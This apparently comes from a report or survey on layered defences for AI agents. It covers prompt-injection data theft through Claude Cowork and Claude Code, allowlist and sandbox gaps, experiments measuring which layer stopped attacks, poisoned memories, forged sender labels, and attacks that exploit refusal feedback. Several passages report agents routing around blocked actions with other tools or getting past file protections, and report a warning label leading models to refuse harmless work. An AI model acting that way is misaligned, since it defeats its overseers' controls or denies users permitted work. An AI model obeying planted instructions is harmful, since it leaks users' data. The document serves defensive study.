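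Only the boundary layer could reliably have stopped the theft, either by blocking the connection to the outside server or by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach. The fix is therefore mostly configuration, and the default settings of Claude Code's sandbox don't fully provide it. Commands can read the credentials unless someone has blocked the folder containing them. When a command tries to connect to a new domain, the software asks the user for permission, but here the attacker has already persuaded the user. A company can choose a stricter setting that blocks unlisted domains without asking, so that the protection doesn't depend on the employee.

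After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on the company's Slack. Someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack and could pick the prompt up. Staff added a distinctive string of text to the thread so that they would notice if this happened.

### What an approved domain allows

The third weakness involved an allowlist that worked as written. Cowork's virtual machine could connect only to approved domains, including the one for Anthropic's API, which the product needs to run. In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated that instructions hidden in a document could make the agent upload a user's confidential files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The upload went through without anyone's approval because the API's domain was on the list.

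PromptArmor, a security company, used Claude Haiku, a small model, for this demonstration. In a related test, the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 also sent out customer records, so a better model reduced the risk but did not remove it.

Anthropic already knew of the weakness. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported it in claude.ai's container in October 2025, as SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* recounts. In claude.ai, the stolen data could include earlier conversations that Claude could access through its memory feature, so a container that lasts one session does not limit a leak to that session's data. Anthropic first closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability, but later told Rehberger that such leaks were in scope.

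Both the instruction layer and the boundary layer failed. The model followed a stranger's instructions, and the boundary layer let one customer's session upload files to another customer's account. The first classification identified only the instruction failure, but ruling out this leak requires fixing the boundary layer.

Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as granting every capability the agent can reach through that domain. Cowork needed Anthropic's API to run the model, but the same API accepts file uploads from anyone with a valid key. EchoLeak exploited the same kind of gap in the approved Teams domain.

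An administrator reviewing a list of allowed domains should therefore consider what each site lets its users do more than whether the company running it is trustworthy. If strangers can open accounts on a site and the agent can upload files there, the site can receive stolen data. Anthropic gives the code-sharing site github.com as an example of a domain broad enough to create this risk. Claude Code's standard network filter would not help much, because it checks only the name of the destination and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it can't tell an upload to the developer's own account from an upload to a stranger's. The program making the request also supplies that name, so a hostile program may be able to disguise where the traffic is going.

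If an agent's credentials give it broad powers on an approved domain, an attacker who controls the agent can use those powers. Anthropic therefore advises developers to make sure an agent can't use its credentials for an approved domain to leak data or trigger further requests.

Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding a proxy, a program that all traffic to the company's interface must pass through. The proxy accepts only requests that carry the token issued to that session, so a request with an attacker's key fails. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because that is the only place where software can tell that a request comes from a Cowork session. On Anthropic's servers, the request looks like any other customer's. The fix covers only one domain, so every other approved site that accepts uploads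 would need its own check.

Anthropic concludes from these incidents that companies should be wary of isolation software they have written themselves, because the established components worked while Anthropic's own proxy failed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes an earlier bug that supports this conclusion. Until the bug was fixed in November 2025, Claude Code's network sandbox allowed all outgoing traffic when it was instructed to block all of it.

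The advice is sound but hard to follow completely. Established components such as gVisor enforce general separation, but a company has to write the rules specific to its own product, such as which account may receive a customer's files. Anthropic's experience is a good reason to keep the code for these rules short and to test it more thoroughly than the rest.

### Isolation that hides activity

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to monitor programs, files and network connections for signs of an attack. Security teams evaluating Cowork asked why this software couldn't monitor the agent's activity. The agent ran inside a virtual machine, and the isolation that contained it also blocked the software, which could detect only a single opaque process from outside.

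In this case, the monitoring layer lost access to the agent's activity because the boundary layer isolated the agent as intended, not because of an attack. A company that suspects a leak needs a record of which files the agent opened and where it sent them, and neither the virtual machine nor a well-trained model can substitute for that record. Monitoring could have kept working only if Anthropic had built it into the isolated environment from the start.

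Anthropic has added monitoring in stages. In May 2026, administrators could retrieve event logs after the fact, which the company admitted was not the same as live monitoring. In June, Cowork's activity was still missing from Anthropic's audit logs and from its Compliance API, which companies use to collect records of what employees do with Claude. The Compliance API has since begun to cover Cowork, and Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes a live stream of events that companies can feed into their own security systems.

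The stream is off until an administrator sets it up. By default, it records that the agent used a tool, whether the call succeeded and how long it took, but not the details of the command. Administrators can add those details for sessions that employees start from the desktop app, but not for sessions started on the web or on a phone.

Even with full details, the stream contains less than endpoint software can collect on an ordinary computer. If the agent runs a script, the stream records the command that started it, while endpoint software could also record each file the script opened and each connection it made. In an attack like PromptArmor's, the default record would show an ordinary, successful tool call. Anthropic makes a similar point about agents misled by a poisoned tool result. It therefore prefers to scan tool results before the model reads them, even though scanning is slower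 and misses some attacks.

An intruder can also hide in the isolated environment. *Claude Cowork VM Boot Image Tamper*, a detection rule from the security software company Elastic, is meant to catch attackers who have already broken into an employee's computer and then replace the system files from which Cowork's virtual machine starts. The attackers could then run their own software inside the virtual machine, where endpoint tools can't inspect it by default. The rule therefore monitors the stored files from outside the virtual machine, where changes to them are visible.

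Claude Code's sandbox shares the computer's operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape, but the commands it confines are ordinary processes that endpoint software can observe. Cowork's cloud sessions don't run on the company's computers, so endpoint software there can't observe them. A company that moves from the sandbox to either version of Cowork gets a stronger barrier around the code but has to rely more on Anthropic's records of what the code did.

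Network traffic is the easiest activity to keep visible because it has to leave the isolated environment. In cloud sessions, it all passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which the agent can't reconfigure. Claude Code also lets companies install their own proxy, which can log every request and, if they set it up to decrypt traffic, inspect the contents. A decrypting proxy could have recorded the unfamiliar key in an upload like PromptArmor's, but anyone who broke into it could also read every password and document the agent legitimately sends.

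## An experiment that records which layer stopped each attack

Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, put a recorder between the agent and its model and used it to work out which layer had stopped each of 1,000 attacks. A network proxy can record what an agent sends out, but if nothing leaves, you can't tell from the proxy's log why the attack failed.

### What a success rate leaves out

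Suppose 20% of test attacks on an email assistant succeed. The other 80% may have failed because the model ignored the planted instruction, or because the model obeyed it and the software refused to send the file. The company needs to know which layer stopped them. If the model ignored the instructions, the test provides no evidence about the software, and if the software blocked all the failed attacks, the model needs attention.

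An attack can also fail because the agent did nothing. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, examined defences on Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated attacks on agents. Where they could credit a defence with lowering the attack success rate, 35 to 69% of the stopped attacks had ended without a tool call. The benchmark counts these as failed attacks, though the agent may not have done the user's task either. In another case, a server rejected every request, and the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%.

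A defence can also get credit for the model's own resistance to well-known attacks, as in the static tests on GPT-5 Mini. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports the same problem with strong commercial models.

### The recorder and the four outcomes

An agent program such as Claude Code assembles each prompt, sends it to a model and acts on the reply. Han routed this traffic through a gateway, which passed each request to the chosen model and saved copies of the request and the reply. Neither the attacker nor the agent program could change these copies. They include any text the program adds to a message, such as a note about where the message came from. If the agent acts without calling the model, the gateway records only indirect evidence of the action, in later requests.

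A judge then reads the record and puts each attack in one of four classes.

| Class | What happened | What stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A: not executed | The model refused, or did only the harmless part of the request | The model |
| B: partly executed | The model began to obey and then stopped on its own | The model |
| C: executed but intercepted | The model obeyed, but the agent's software blocked the action | The software |
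| D: successful | The attacker obtained the secret information | Nothing |

Classes A and B are successes of the instruction layer, and class C is a success of the boundary layer. Each attack is classified only by its outcome. An attack belongs in class D if the attacker gets the information, even if the model recognised the attack before obeying. It belongs in class C if the software blocks it, even if the model refuses afterwards.

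With A, B, C and D as the number of attacks in each class and N as the total, the four rates are

refusal rate = A / N

breach rate = (B + C + D) / N

interception rate = C / N

penetration rate = D / N

The penetration rate is the usual attack success rate, as a share of attempts. The refusal and breach rates always add up to 100%.

### The same success rate with different repairs

Two companies might each test an email assistant with 100 planted instructions. One company's model rarely follows such instructions, but its software puts few limits on what the model can do. The other company uses a model that often follows them and software that strictly limits its actions.

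| | Careful model, loose software | Gullible model, strict software |
|---|---|---|
| Not executed (A) | 78 | 10 |
| Partly executed (B) | 2 | 5 |
| Executed but intercepted (C) | 0 | 65 |
| Successful (D) | 20 | 20 |
| Refusal rate | 78% | 10% |
| Breach rate | 22% | 90% |
| Interception rate | 0% | 65% |
| Penetration rate | 20% | 20% |

Attacks succeeded against both assistants 20% of the time. The company with permissive software should restrict what its assistant can reach, for example with a recipient allowlist, because nothing stopped an attack once the model had fully obeyed it. The company with the model that obeys more attacks would gain most from a model that refuses more often. That company should also find out how 20 attacks got past software that stopped 65 others.

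If an attacker found wording that the models always obeyed, all 100 attacks would succeed against the assistant with the loose software. About 24 in 100 would succeed against the assistant with the strict software, if that software kept stopping attacks at the same rate as in the experiment, where it stopped 65 of the 85 that reached it.

### Three agent programs and five models

Han tested three agent programs, Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code, with five models from Chinese companies: Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.7 Code, DeepSeek V4 Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GLM-5.3. In each attack, a planted instruction arrived in a message from another agent, and the attacker wanted the contents of a decoy file. Han ran each of three versions of the attack 20 times on all 15 combinations of program and model, for a total of 900 runs. Another 100 runs tested labels on untrusted content.

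Of the 900 attacks, the models refused 451 (50.1%) and stopped partway through 124 (13.8%). The software intercepted 82 (9.1%), and 243 (27.0%) succeeded. The results differed between the programs. The last column of the table is calculated from Han's totals.

| Agent program | Refused | Partly executed or intercepted | Successful | Successful, as a share of attacks not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
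| Hermes | 69.3% | 18.7% | 12.0% | 39% |
| OpenClaw | 35.0% | 41.0% | 24.0% | 37% |
| Claude Code | 46.0% | 9.0% | 45.0% | 83% |

Attacks succeeded about half as often on OpenClaw as on Claude Code. The models refused less often on OpenClaw, but far more attacks failed there after the model failed to refuse them. Hermes and OpenClaw were about equally good at stopping such attacks, so Hermes's advantage over OpenClaw came almost entirely from refusals.

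These figures don't measure the security of the products themselves. Han ran Claude Code on other companies' models instead of Claude, and had to add a connection to other agents because the program has none. As Han set them up, none of the three programs limited the kinds of task a particular sender could request. A real deployment might have such limits, so Han treats the success rates as an upper bound for this kind of access.

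The results for individual combinations vary even more. Only OpenClaw with GLM-5.3 resisted all three versions of the attack completely. With Kimi K2.7 Code, one version succeeded in every run on Claude Code, in 35% of runs on Hermes and in none on OpenClaw. In all of those OpenClaw runs, the model failed to refuse and the program's software stopped the attack. With only 20 runs per combination, the 35% is compatible with a true rate from about 18 to 57%.

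The recordings also help explain why the software intercepted so few attacks. After a program blocked an action, the model often tried to get the same result through another tool that the program's rule did not cover. Researchers found a similar gap in Copilot's link filter, but in this experiment the model looked for a way around the block by itself.

Han also found that the same model, given the same prompt, refused in some runs and obeyed in others, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will refuse next time.

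### What the attacks could not test

Han chose attacks that would produce all four outcomes in order to test the method. They were not the strongest possible attacks, and they followed a fixed script whatever the agent replied, so the overall 27% does not estimate how often a determined attacker would succeed. The comparison between programs is more informative because all three faced the same attacks, but stronger attacks could change the order. If the models stopped refusing, Hermes would probably lose most of its lead over OpenClaw.

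A strong model can also leave the software untested. In one version of the attack, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused all 20 times on Hermes. The interception rate there is 0%, but only because no attack reached Hermes's controls. It helps to count only the attacks that reached the software. That rate, C / (C + D), is 82 out of 325, or 25%, for the whole experiment. Even this is a rough measure, because the attacks that get past a careful model may differ from those that get past a less careful one. A more direct test would replace the model with one that always obeys, as Aljumaily and colleagues did in their simulation.

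The four classes also leave out the monitoring layer unless it blocks the attack. If a theft sets off an alarm and the company cuts off the agent within a minute, the theft still belongs in class D, along with one that nobody notices for a month.

### How reliable the judge was

The recordings were too long for people to read in full, so an AI agent judged them. Han tried six candidates on 90 runs that people had already classified, two from each combination of attack, program and model. Two judges will sometimes agree by luck, so Han measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

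κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The chosen judge, Claude Code running on DeepSeek Flash, agreed with the human labels in 93.9% of cases on average over two rounds. Chance agreement would have been about 40%, which gives a kappa of 0.899. This kappa is probably a little high, because Han used the same 90 runs to choose the best judge and to measure its agreement with the human labels.

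The judge then classified each of the 900 runs twice, and people decided the 94 cases in which the two verdicts differed or the judge could not decide. The option to abstain matters because a model may fail to grade attacks that succeeded. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of defences against jailbreaks, the grading model refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses, at least 152 of which were successful attacks. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points per defence.

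Han's judge matched the human labels on every successful attack in the sample, so the penetration rates are probably sound. Classes B and C are easier to confuse, which is a problem because the distinction between them determines whether the model or the software is recorded as having stopped the attack. In a follow-up study, Han combined the two classes for analysis.

### Labels for each channel

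The recordings suggest why Hermes had a high refusal rate. When a message arrives from another agent, Hermes adds a label warning the model that the sender is untrusted. OpenClaw's label only identifies the message as coming from another agent, and Claude Code adds no label. The agent program therefore contributed to the class A refusals by changing what the model read. The four classes record only where an attack stopped, so a further experiment is needed to find the cause.

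Han ran three such tests on Hermes with DeepSeek V4 Pro, each covering a different channel through which text reaches the model. Each figure comes from 20 runs.

| Channel | Without a warning label | With a warning label |
|---|---|---|
| Message from another agent | 60% of attacks succeeded | The model refused all |
| Description of a malicious tool already installed | 95% succeeded | The model refused all |
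| Memory of an earlier successful attack | 35% succeeded | The model refused all |

Spotlighting marks all outside text in the same way, whereas these labels depend on the channel. Han considers them part of a separate "envelope layer", which also includes rules about who may send what through each channel. But a rule that rejects a sender is a boundary control, while a label is more text for the model to read, so it belongs to the instruction layer and only makes the model less likely to obey an attack. Even with 20 refusals out of 20, the true failure rate could be as high as about 16%. Han also chose this combination because its results differed most between Hermes and the other programs, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

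### Forged origins and past experience

Later in October, *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) tested the labels on all three programs and all five models. The neutral label identified the message only as coming from another agent, and the warning label was Hermes's own. In half of the labelled runs, the attacker added a line claiming that the message came directly from the user. The table gives breach rates, meaning the share of attacks that the model did not refuse. Each rate is based on 100 runs.

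| Agent program | No label | Neutral label | Warning label | Warning label, forged origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 28% | 23% |
| Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 13% | 52% |
| Hermes | – | 72% | 34% | 52% |

Without forgery, the warning label worked well on every program. On Claude Code, it cut the share of attacks that fully succeeded from 68% to 2%. But one forged line raised the breach rate there from 13% to 52%, which fits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues found. The forgery made no clear difference on OpenClaw. With the warning label and no forgery, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 Max refused every attack, while Kimi K2.7 Code failed to refuse 62% of them.

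The agent's memory had an even larger effect than the labels. Han gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a note that appeared to come from its own past and recorded that it had carried out or refused a similar request. Across four set-ups, the breach rate was 40% without a note, 81% with a memory of obeying and 6% with a memory of refusing. On Claude Code with the warning label, a memory of obeying raised the breach rate from 10% to 80%. One successful attack may make the next one easier if the agent remembers it as routine work. Han did not label the memories in these runs, but in the earlier test on Hermes, a label on the memory had restored the refusals.

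Some of these figures may be unstable. When Han repeated the attack on OpenClaw without a label, 73% of attempts succeeded, compared with 35% in the first study. The program and the models were nominally the same, and none of the five companies had announced a new version in the meantime. Han suggests that unannounced updates or a changed limit on the length of one model's output may have caused the difference. Because the unlabelled and labelled runs took place on different days, such changes may also explain part of the labels' apparent benefit.

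To check this, Han alternated runs with no label and runs with the neutral label within a single day. The breach rate was still lower with the neutral label, by 10 percentage points on OpenClaw and 17 on Claude Code, but with 30 runs per condition neither difference was statistically significant. Han did not retest the warning label this way. Its effect of 56 to 61 points is too large to dismiss, but the exact size is uncertain.

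Seemingly trivial details can also shift a success rate. Bounite and Iklassov changed only the order of an agent's tool list, and the rate moved by up to 19 points. A comparison of two defences is unreliable if such details differ between the runs.

The warning label can also stop legitimate work. Han had another agent request a harmless change, the addition of a calculator tool. On OpenClaw, the label did not affect how often the agent completed this task. On Claude Code with GLM-5.3, completed tasks fell from 20 out of 20 to none because the model refused every time. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, they fell from 19 to 3, and the program's protection for sensitive files stopped the other 17. MiniMax-M3 still completed all 20, in several cases by getting around that protection. Recording which layer stopped the task helps a company choose a fix. Rewording the label could fix GLM-5.3's refusals, but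 DeepSeek's failures might require a change to the file rules.

### Seven layers and four time scales

Han's experiment covers a small part of what an attacker might do to an agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) covers a much wider range, sorting 116 papers into a grid of seven layers and four time scales. These layers are the parts of a system that an attacker can target, so they do not correspond to the division into instruction, boundary and monitoring defences.

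The time scale measures the gap between planting an attack and the harm it causes. In the email assistant, an instruction acts within one model call if the model obeys it at once, within one session if it affects a later step of the same conversation, and across sessions if the assistant saves it to memory and obeys it weeks later. The last category covers attacks that are not tied to sessions, such as a hidden trigger put into the model during training, and gradual changes in behaviour that have no single cause.

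The numbers below are papers of all kinds, including defences and benchmarks. Some papers fall into several cells, so the total is 144.

| Layer | One model call | One session | Across sessions | Not tied to sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation (the trained model) | 13 | 9, no defence | 4, no defence | 6, no defence |
| Cognitive (reasoning and plans) | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Memory | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
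| Tool execution | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3, no defence |
| Coordination between agents | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1, no defence |
| Ecosystem (add-ons, software packages, model files) | 8 | 3 | 1, no defence | 0, no defence |
| Governance (logs and accountability) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The survey lists no published defence for seven cells of its grid. Chu reports documented attacks in three of them: tool execution and coordination between agents, both on the longest time scale, and the ecosystem across sessions. The count of three looks too low, because Chu also describes working attacks that use hidden triggers and places research on them in the foundation layer on the longest time scale, another cell with no defence.

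Even the cells with a defence may be poorly protected, because Chu counted a defence wherever its general type is supposed to apply, whether or not anyone had shown that it works there. For attacks through tools that act across sessions, the only defence is human review. The Claude Code testers accepted most of the dangerous commands they were shown, which is a reason not to rely on human review.

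Benchmarks are even scarcer. Chu lists ten, including AgentDojo, but none covers the two longer time scales, which leaves 14 of the 28 cells without a benchmark. None covers the ecosystem or governance layers either, which would bring the total to 18. But the list is incomplete. Elsewhere the survey describes two benchmarks for attacks through tool servers, which belong to the ecosystem layer, and one for hidden triggers in models. The gap is clearest for attacks that act across sessions, for which the survey describes no benchmark.

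The three highest layers on the two longer time scales make up six of the 28 cells but contain only nine of the 144 entries, or 6.3%. Chu judges the threats there to be the most severe, but the paper counts can't confirm this. One person assigned all the papers to cells, so the individual numbers are uncertain. When Chu varied the assignments, the share stayed below 9%, so the shortage of research in this area doesn't depend on a few debatable choices.

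Chu also proves that a defence which reads only one layer's data cannot detect an attack that changes only another layer's data. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and it is a good reason not to expect a filter on user messages to find a poisoned memory. But real layers are less separate than the proof assumes. In Han's experiments, a label added by the agent program and a note in the model's memory each changed what the model refused.

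Those memory runs also test, on a small scale, whether an effect lasts across sessions, because Han cleared the conversation after writing each note and kept only the memory. But Han wrote the notes directly into the agent's memory, so the runs did not measure whether an attacker could have put them there.

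## A proposal for calculating the combined strength of layers

Recordings like Han's show which layer stopped a past attack. A company deciding whether to deploy an agent also wants to predict how often its defences will fail together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a field in which "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate the combined strength of layers. It is a position paper without experiments and is mainly about safety, meaning accidents and mistakes. It lists prompt injection among the causes of failure but does not model in any detail an attacker who studies the layers and chooses what to send them. The arithmetic also works for security, but its inputs are much harder to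 trust there.

### Contracts between layers

The proposal gives each layer an assume-guarantee contract, an idea that engineers first used to verify hardware and software. Such a contract guarantees that a component will behave in a stated way if an assumption is true. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) added probabilities to these contracts for industries such as car-making, where a manufacturer buys whole subsystems from suppliers. The manufacturer can tell a supplier how the inputs will vary and ask for a part that behaves correctly in 90% of runs.

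If a component's assumption is false, its guarantee no longer applies, and the component satisfies its contract whatever it does. Bensalem and colleagues chain the contracts so that each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. A mistake in the first layer can therefore void the later guarantees even if the later layers work as designed.

The proposal's example is a robot in a care home that follows plans written by a language model. A caregiver asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring them water if they need it, and avoid disturbing anyone during rest periods.

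| Layer | When it checks | What it guarantees | In the care home |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes anything | The plan fits the request, the rules and ethical limits | Rejects a plan that leaves out the water, or one that crosses a bathroom with the cameras on |
| Operational | Once sensors show the current conditions, and again as they change | The robot acts only in conditions that its certificate covers | Blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor |
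| Functional | Continuously while the robot moves | No collisions and no excessive force | Stops when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the arm's force as it hands over the water |

Lower layers also report problems to higher ones. For example, if rearranged furniture blocks the delivery in Room 18, the functional layer reports this to the operational layer, and the software can make a new plan.

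Bensalem and colleagues leave out the model's training and consider only checks outside the model, which they divide into layers by when the information needed for each check becomes available. These layers don't correspond to the instruction, boundary and monitoring layers.

### Why one check is not enough

Suppose the robot has the same plan on two days, but Room 15 is open on one and closed on the other. A check that reads only the plan has to give the same result both times, so it is wrong on one of the days. Similarly, two runs can begin with the same plan in the same conditions, but a resident may step in front of the robot in only one of them. A check that finishes before the robot moves can't distinguish these runs.

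Leaving all the checks until the robot is moving doesn't work either, because by then it may already have entered a room without permission. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that a safe design needs at least three stages. They offer a proof that any design with fewer stages either breaks one of these requirements or contains three stages inside a single component.

The second possibility weakens the conclusion, because one program could run the whole time, make all three checks at the right moments, and still count as three layers with hidden boundaries under the proof. The argument therefore shows only that the checks must happen at three different times. The case for separate components is more practical, since people can test and audit each one.

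The last stage also depends on a machine moving through the physical world, which an email assistant doesn't do, but the general point still applies. Whether the assistant may send a message to a supplier depends on which files it has read, and nobody can determine this by checking the manager's request in advance.

### When any single failure causes harm

The three layers of the robot guard different properties, and the robot is safe only if all of them hold. The chain rule of probability gives the exact result:

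P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

U, O and F stand for the guarantees of the user, operational and functional layers. The formula uses each layer's success rate in the cases where the earlier layers have succeeded, so it does not assume that failures are independent. This rate may differ from the layer's overall success rate. If the user layer rejects awkward plans, for instance, the operational layer may succeed more often on the rest.

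A company that knows only each layer's own success rate, p_i, can still calculate a lower bound:

P(safe) ≥ 1 − Σ(1 − p_i)

The sum of the layers' failure rates gives the system's failure rate in the worst case, where no two layers fail on the same run. Three layers that each succeed 99% of the time therefore give at least 97% safety. If their failures are independent, the figure rises only slightly, to 97.03%, and if all three always fail on the same runs, it rises to 99%.

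Bensalem and colleagues work through the robot example with illustrative success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%. The lower bound is 77%, so the robot might violate one of its guarantees in almost a quarter of runs. Using the chain rule and assuming that earlier layers make the later ones' work easier, they get 85.7%. If worn sensors reduce the operational layer to 75%, the lower bound drops to 62%. Raising both of the other layers to 99% brings the bound back only to 73%, and the whole system can never be safer than its weakest layer.

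One of the proposal's formulas is wrong. It adds the rates at which pairs of layers fail together to the lower bound above, and the proposal presents the result as a better lower bound. In the proposal's own example, the formula gives 83.0%, higher than the exact value of 82.6% calculated from the same figures. The formula gives an upper bound, so a company that used it as a safety certificate would overstate its safety.

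### When every layer has to fail

By contrast, the email assistant's three defences against theft (the model's training, the recipient allowlist and the detector) all guard the same property, that the price agreements don't reach a stranger. An attack succeeds only if it gets past all three. If their failures are independent, the miss rates multiply, so three layers that each miss 10% of attacks together let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they all miss the same attacks, 10% get through, the same as with a single layer.

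| | Layers guard different properties | Layers guard the same property |
|---|---|---|
| Harm requires | Any one failure | A failure of every layer |
| Example | Each layer succeeds 99% of the time | Each layer misses 10% of attacks |
| Failures never overlap | 97% safe | No attacks get through |
| Failures are independent | 97.03% safe | 0.1% of attacks get through |
| Failures always coincide | 99% safe | 10% of attacks get through |

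For two layers with miss rates m₁ and m₂ that see the same inputs, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives the exact share of attacks that both miss:

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, they jointly miss 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5 and 10% when it is 1.

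With three or more layers, these pairwise correlations don't determine the combined miss rate. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks and every pair jointly misses exactly 1%, as independent layers would. All three together might still miss anywhere from 0% to 1% of attacks, and the upper end is ten times what multiplication predicts. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all the models it compared failed together on 5.2% of mathematics questions, about two and a half times the share predicted by a statistical model fitted to the correlations. But on a set of graduate-level science questions, the models never all failed on the same question.

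Most real systems combine both arrangements. A cautious estimate of the total risk is the sum, over each kind of harm, of the chance that every layer guarding against it fails. If three independent layers each miss 10% of thefts, theft contributes 0.1%. If only the model's judgement protects the manager from misleading summaries, and it misses 10% of attempts to plant one, that harm contributes 10%. If both kinds of attack are tried, the chance that at least one succeeds is at most 10.1%, and a fourth layer against theft would barely change it.

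### How much a second layer adds in practice

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether miss rates multiply, using 560 dangerous actions that an agent might propose. Four language models and a program with 174 rules that match patterns in text judged each action. Two of the models each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. The program alone missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both the program and one of those two models, close to the 1.4% that multiplication predicts.

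Yang converts such results into an effective number of layers:

n = ln(J) / ln(g)

J is the share of attacks that every layer misses, and g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. Two independent layers have a combined strength of 2. When Yang counted a referral to a human as a miss, pairs of models had a combined strength of 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the program and a model together reached 1.9 to 2.1. Using models from different companies helped little. For example, a pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek reached 1.26.

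The program's advantage is less certain than these figures suggest. Yang detected no correlation between its misses and the models', but the data were too limited to show that the misses were independent. On another research team's collection of risky commands, their misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

Improving a single layer may also not strengthen the whole stack. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the program's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught nothing that had got past any group of three models. A company that judged the new rules by the program's miss rate alone would have overestimated how much they added to a stack that already included three of the models.

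### Why an attacker upsets the estimate

All these rates describe a fixed collection of cases. Delahaye and Caillaud distinguish between inputs that follow a known probability distribution and inputs that may take any value. In their theory, a 90% success rate applies only to the first kind, and the component must work for every possible value of the second. A stranger's email is an input of the second kind. A classifier that catches 99% of a sample of malicious emails is therefore not guaranteed to catch 99% of the emails from someone who can keep rewriting them until the classifier misses one.

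In the robot calculation, Bensalem and colleagues based the operational layer's 90% success rate partly on a study in which language models failed to notice 12.2% of requests outside their permitted subject. When the requests were altered to deceive the models, the failure rate was 70.7%. A purpose-built checker should do better than a bare language model, as Bensalem and colleagues assume. But if an attacker could reduce the operational layer's success rate to 29%, the lower bound for the whole system would fall from 77% to 16%.

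An attacker also benefits when layers miss the same attacks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers that models gave to test questions. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes. The test used ordinary questions, not attacks, but the results are a reason to doubt that replacing two judges with more accurate ones will make their failures more independent.

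An attacker also benefits from learning which layer refused a request, because they can then work on one layer at a time. Similarly, a three-digit lock has 1,000 combinations, but a thief who can feel each digit click into place needs at most 30 tries.

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) measured the danger on a pipeline with a request filter, a model and an answer filter. The attacks sought answers to clearly harmful questions, so they tested jailbreaking rather than planted instructions.

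| Attack on the pipeline | Harmful questions answered |
|---|---|
| Existing attack, not designed for layered defences | 0% |
| STACK, with feedback about which layer refused | 71% |
| STACK, developed on a different pipeline, without that feedback | 33% |

The 71% comes from the most successful of four versions of the attack. Feedback probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 71% and 33%, because the researchers developed the second attack on a substitute pipeline, with only about 3% as much computing time. The models were also small, though the filters were strict enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests, more than most products could tolerate.

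The layers still gave some protection, since even the best version of STACK got fewer answers than an ordinary attack on the unprotected model. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making every refusal look alike and take the same time, whichever layer it came from. The company still needs to record which layer refused in its private logs, since Han's four outcome classes depend on it.

Separate tests of each layer can't replace an attack on the whole system. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* describes a stack of six defences against jailbreaks on an older open model. Attacks on the individual defences suggested that 47% of harmful requests would get past all six, but 57% got past the assembled stack. The best single defence let through 65%, so the stack improved on it by 8 percentage points instead of the expected 18. None of the four assembled pairs did better than its stronger member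 alone.

Part of the gap may be due to chance. The prediction counted a request as blocked if any one of six separate attacks failed, and these attacks don't give the same result every time. But combining the defences also had effects that testing them separately could not reveal. With a seventh defence added, the stack should have refused 60 of 100 harmless requests, based on the separate tests. It refused 83, including 23 that no defence had refused alone.

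### Objections and open problems

Bensalem and colleagues regard training safety directly into a model as a complement to contracts, because a certifier needs separate claims to check. They think training alone is unlikely to be enough. They agree that certainty is better than a probability where engineers can get it. But a language model may write a different plan each time, and sensors are unreliable, so a claim about the whole system has to be probabilistic.

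They limit the proposal to agents that can wait before acting, because three checks in a row take time. They also admit that a layer could satisfy its contract by blocking every action, and their theory has no way to weigh safety against usefulness. That is a serious omission for anyone choosing defences, as Chen and colleagues' nearly useless stack of four shows.

The largest open problem is measuring the probabilities. Standard statistical methods assume independent samples from a stable process, but each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it. Bensalem and colleagues list several methods that relax this assumption, but none yet handles a chain of different layers. Each estimate also has a margin of error, and the margins grow when the company combines the estimates.

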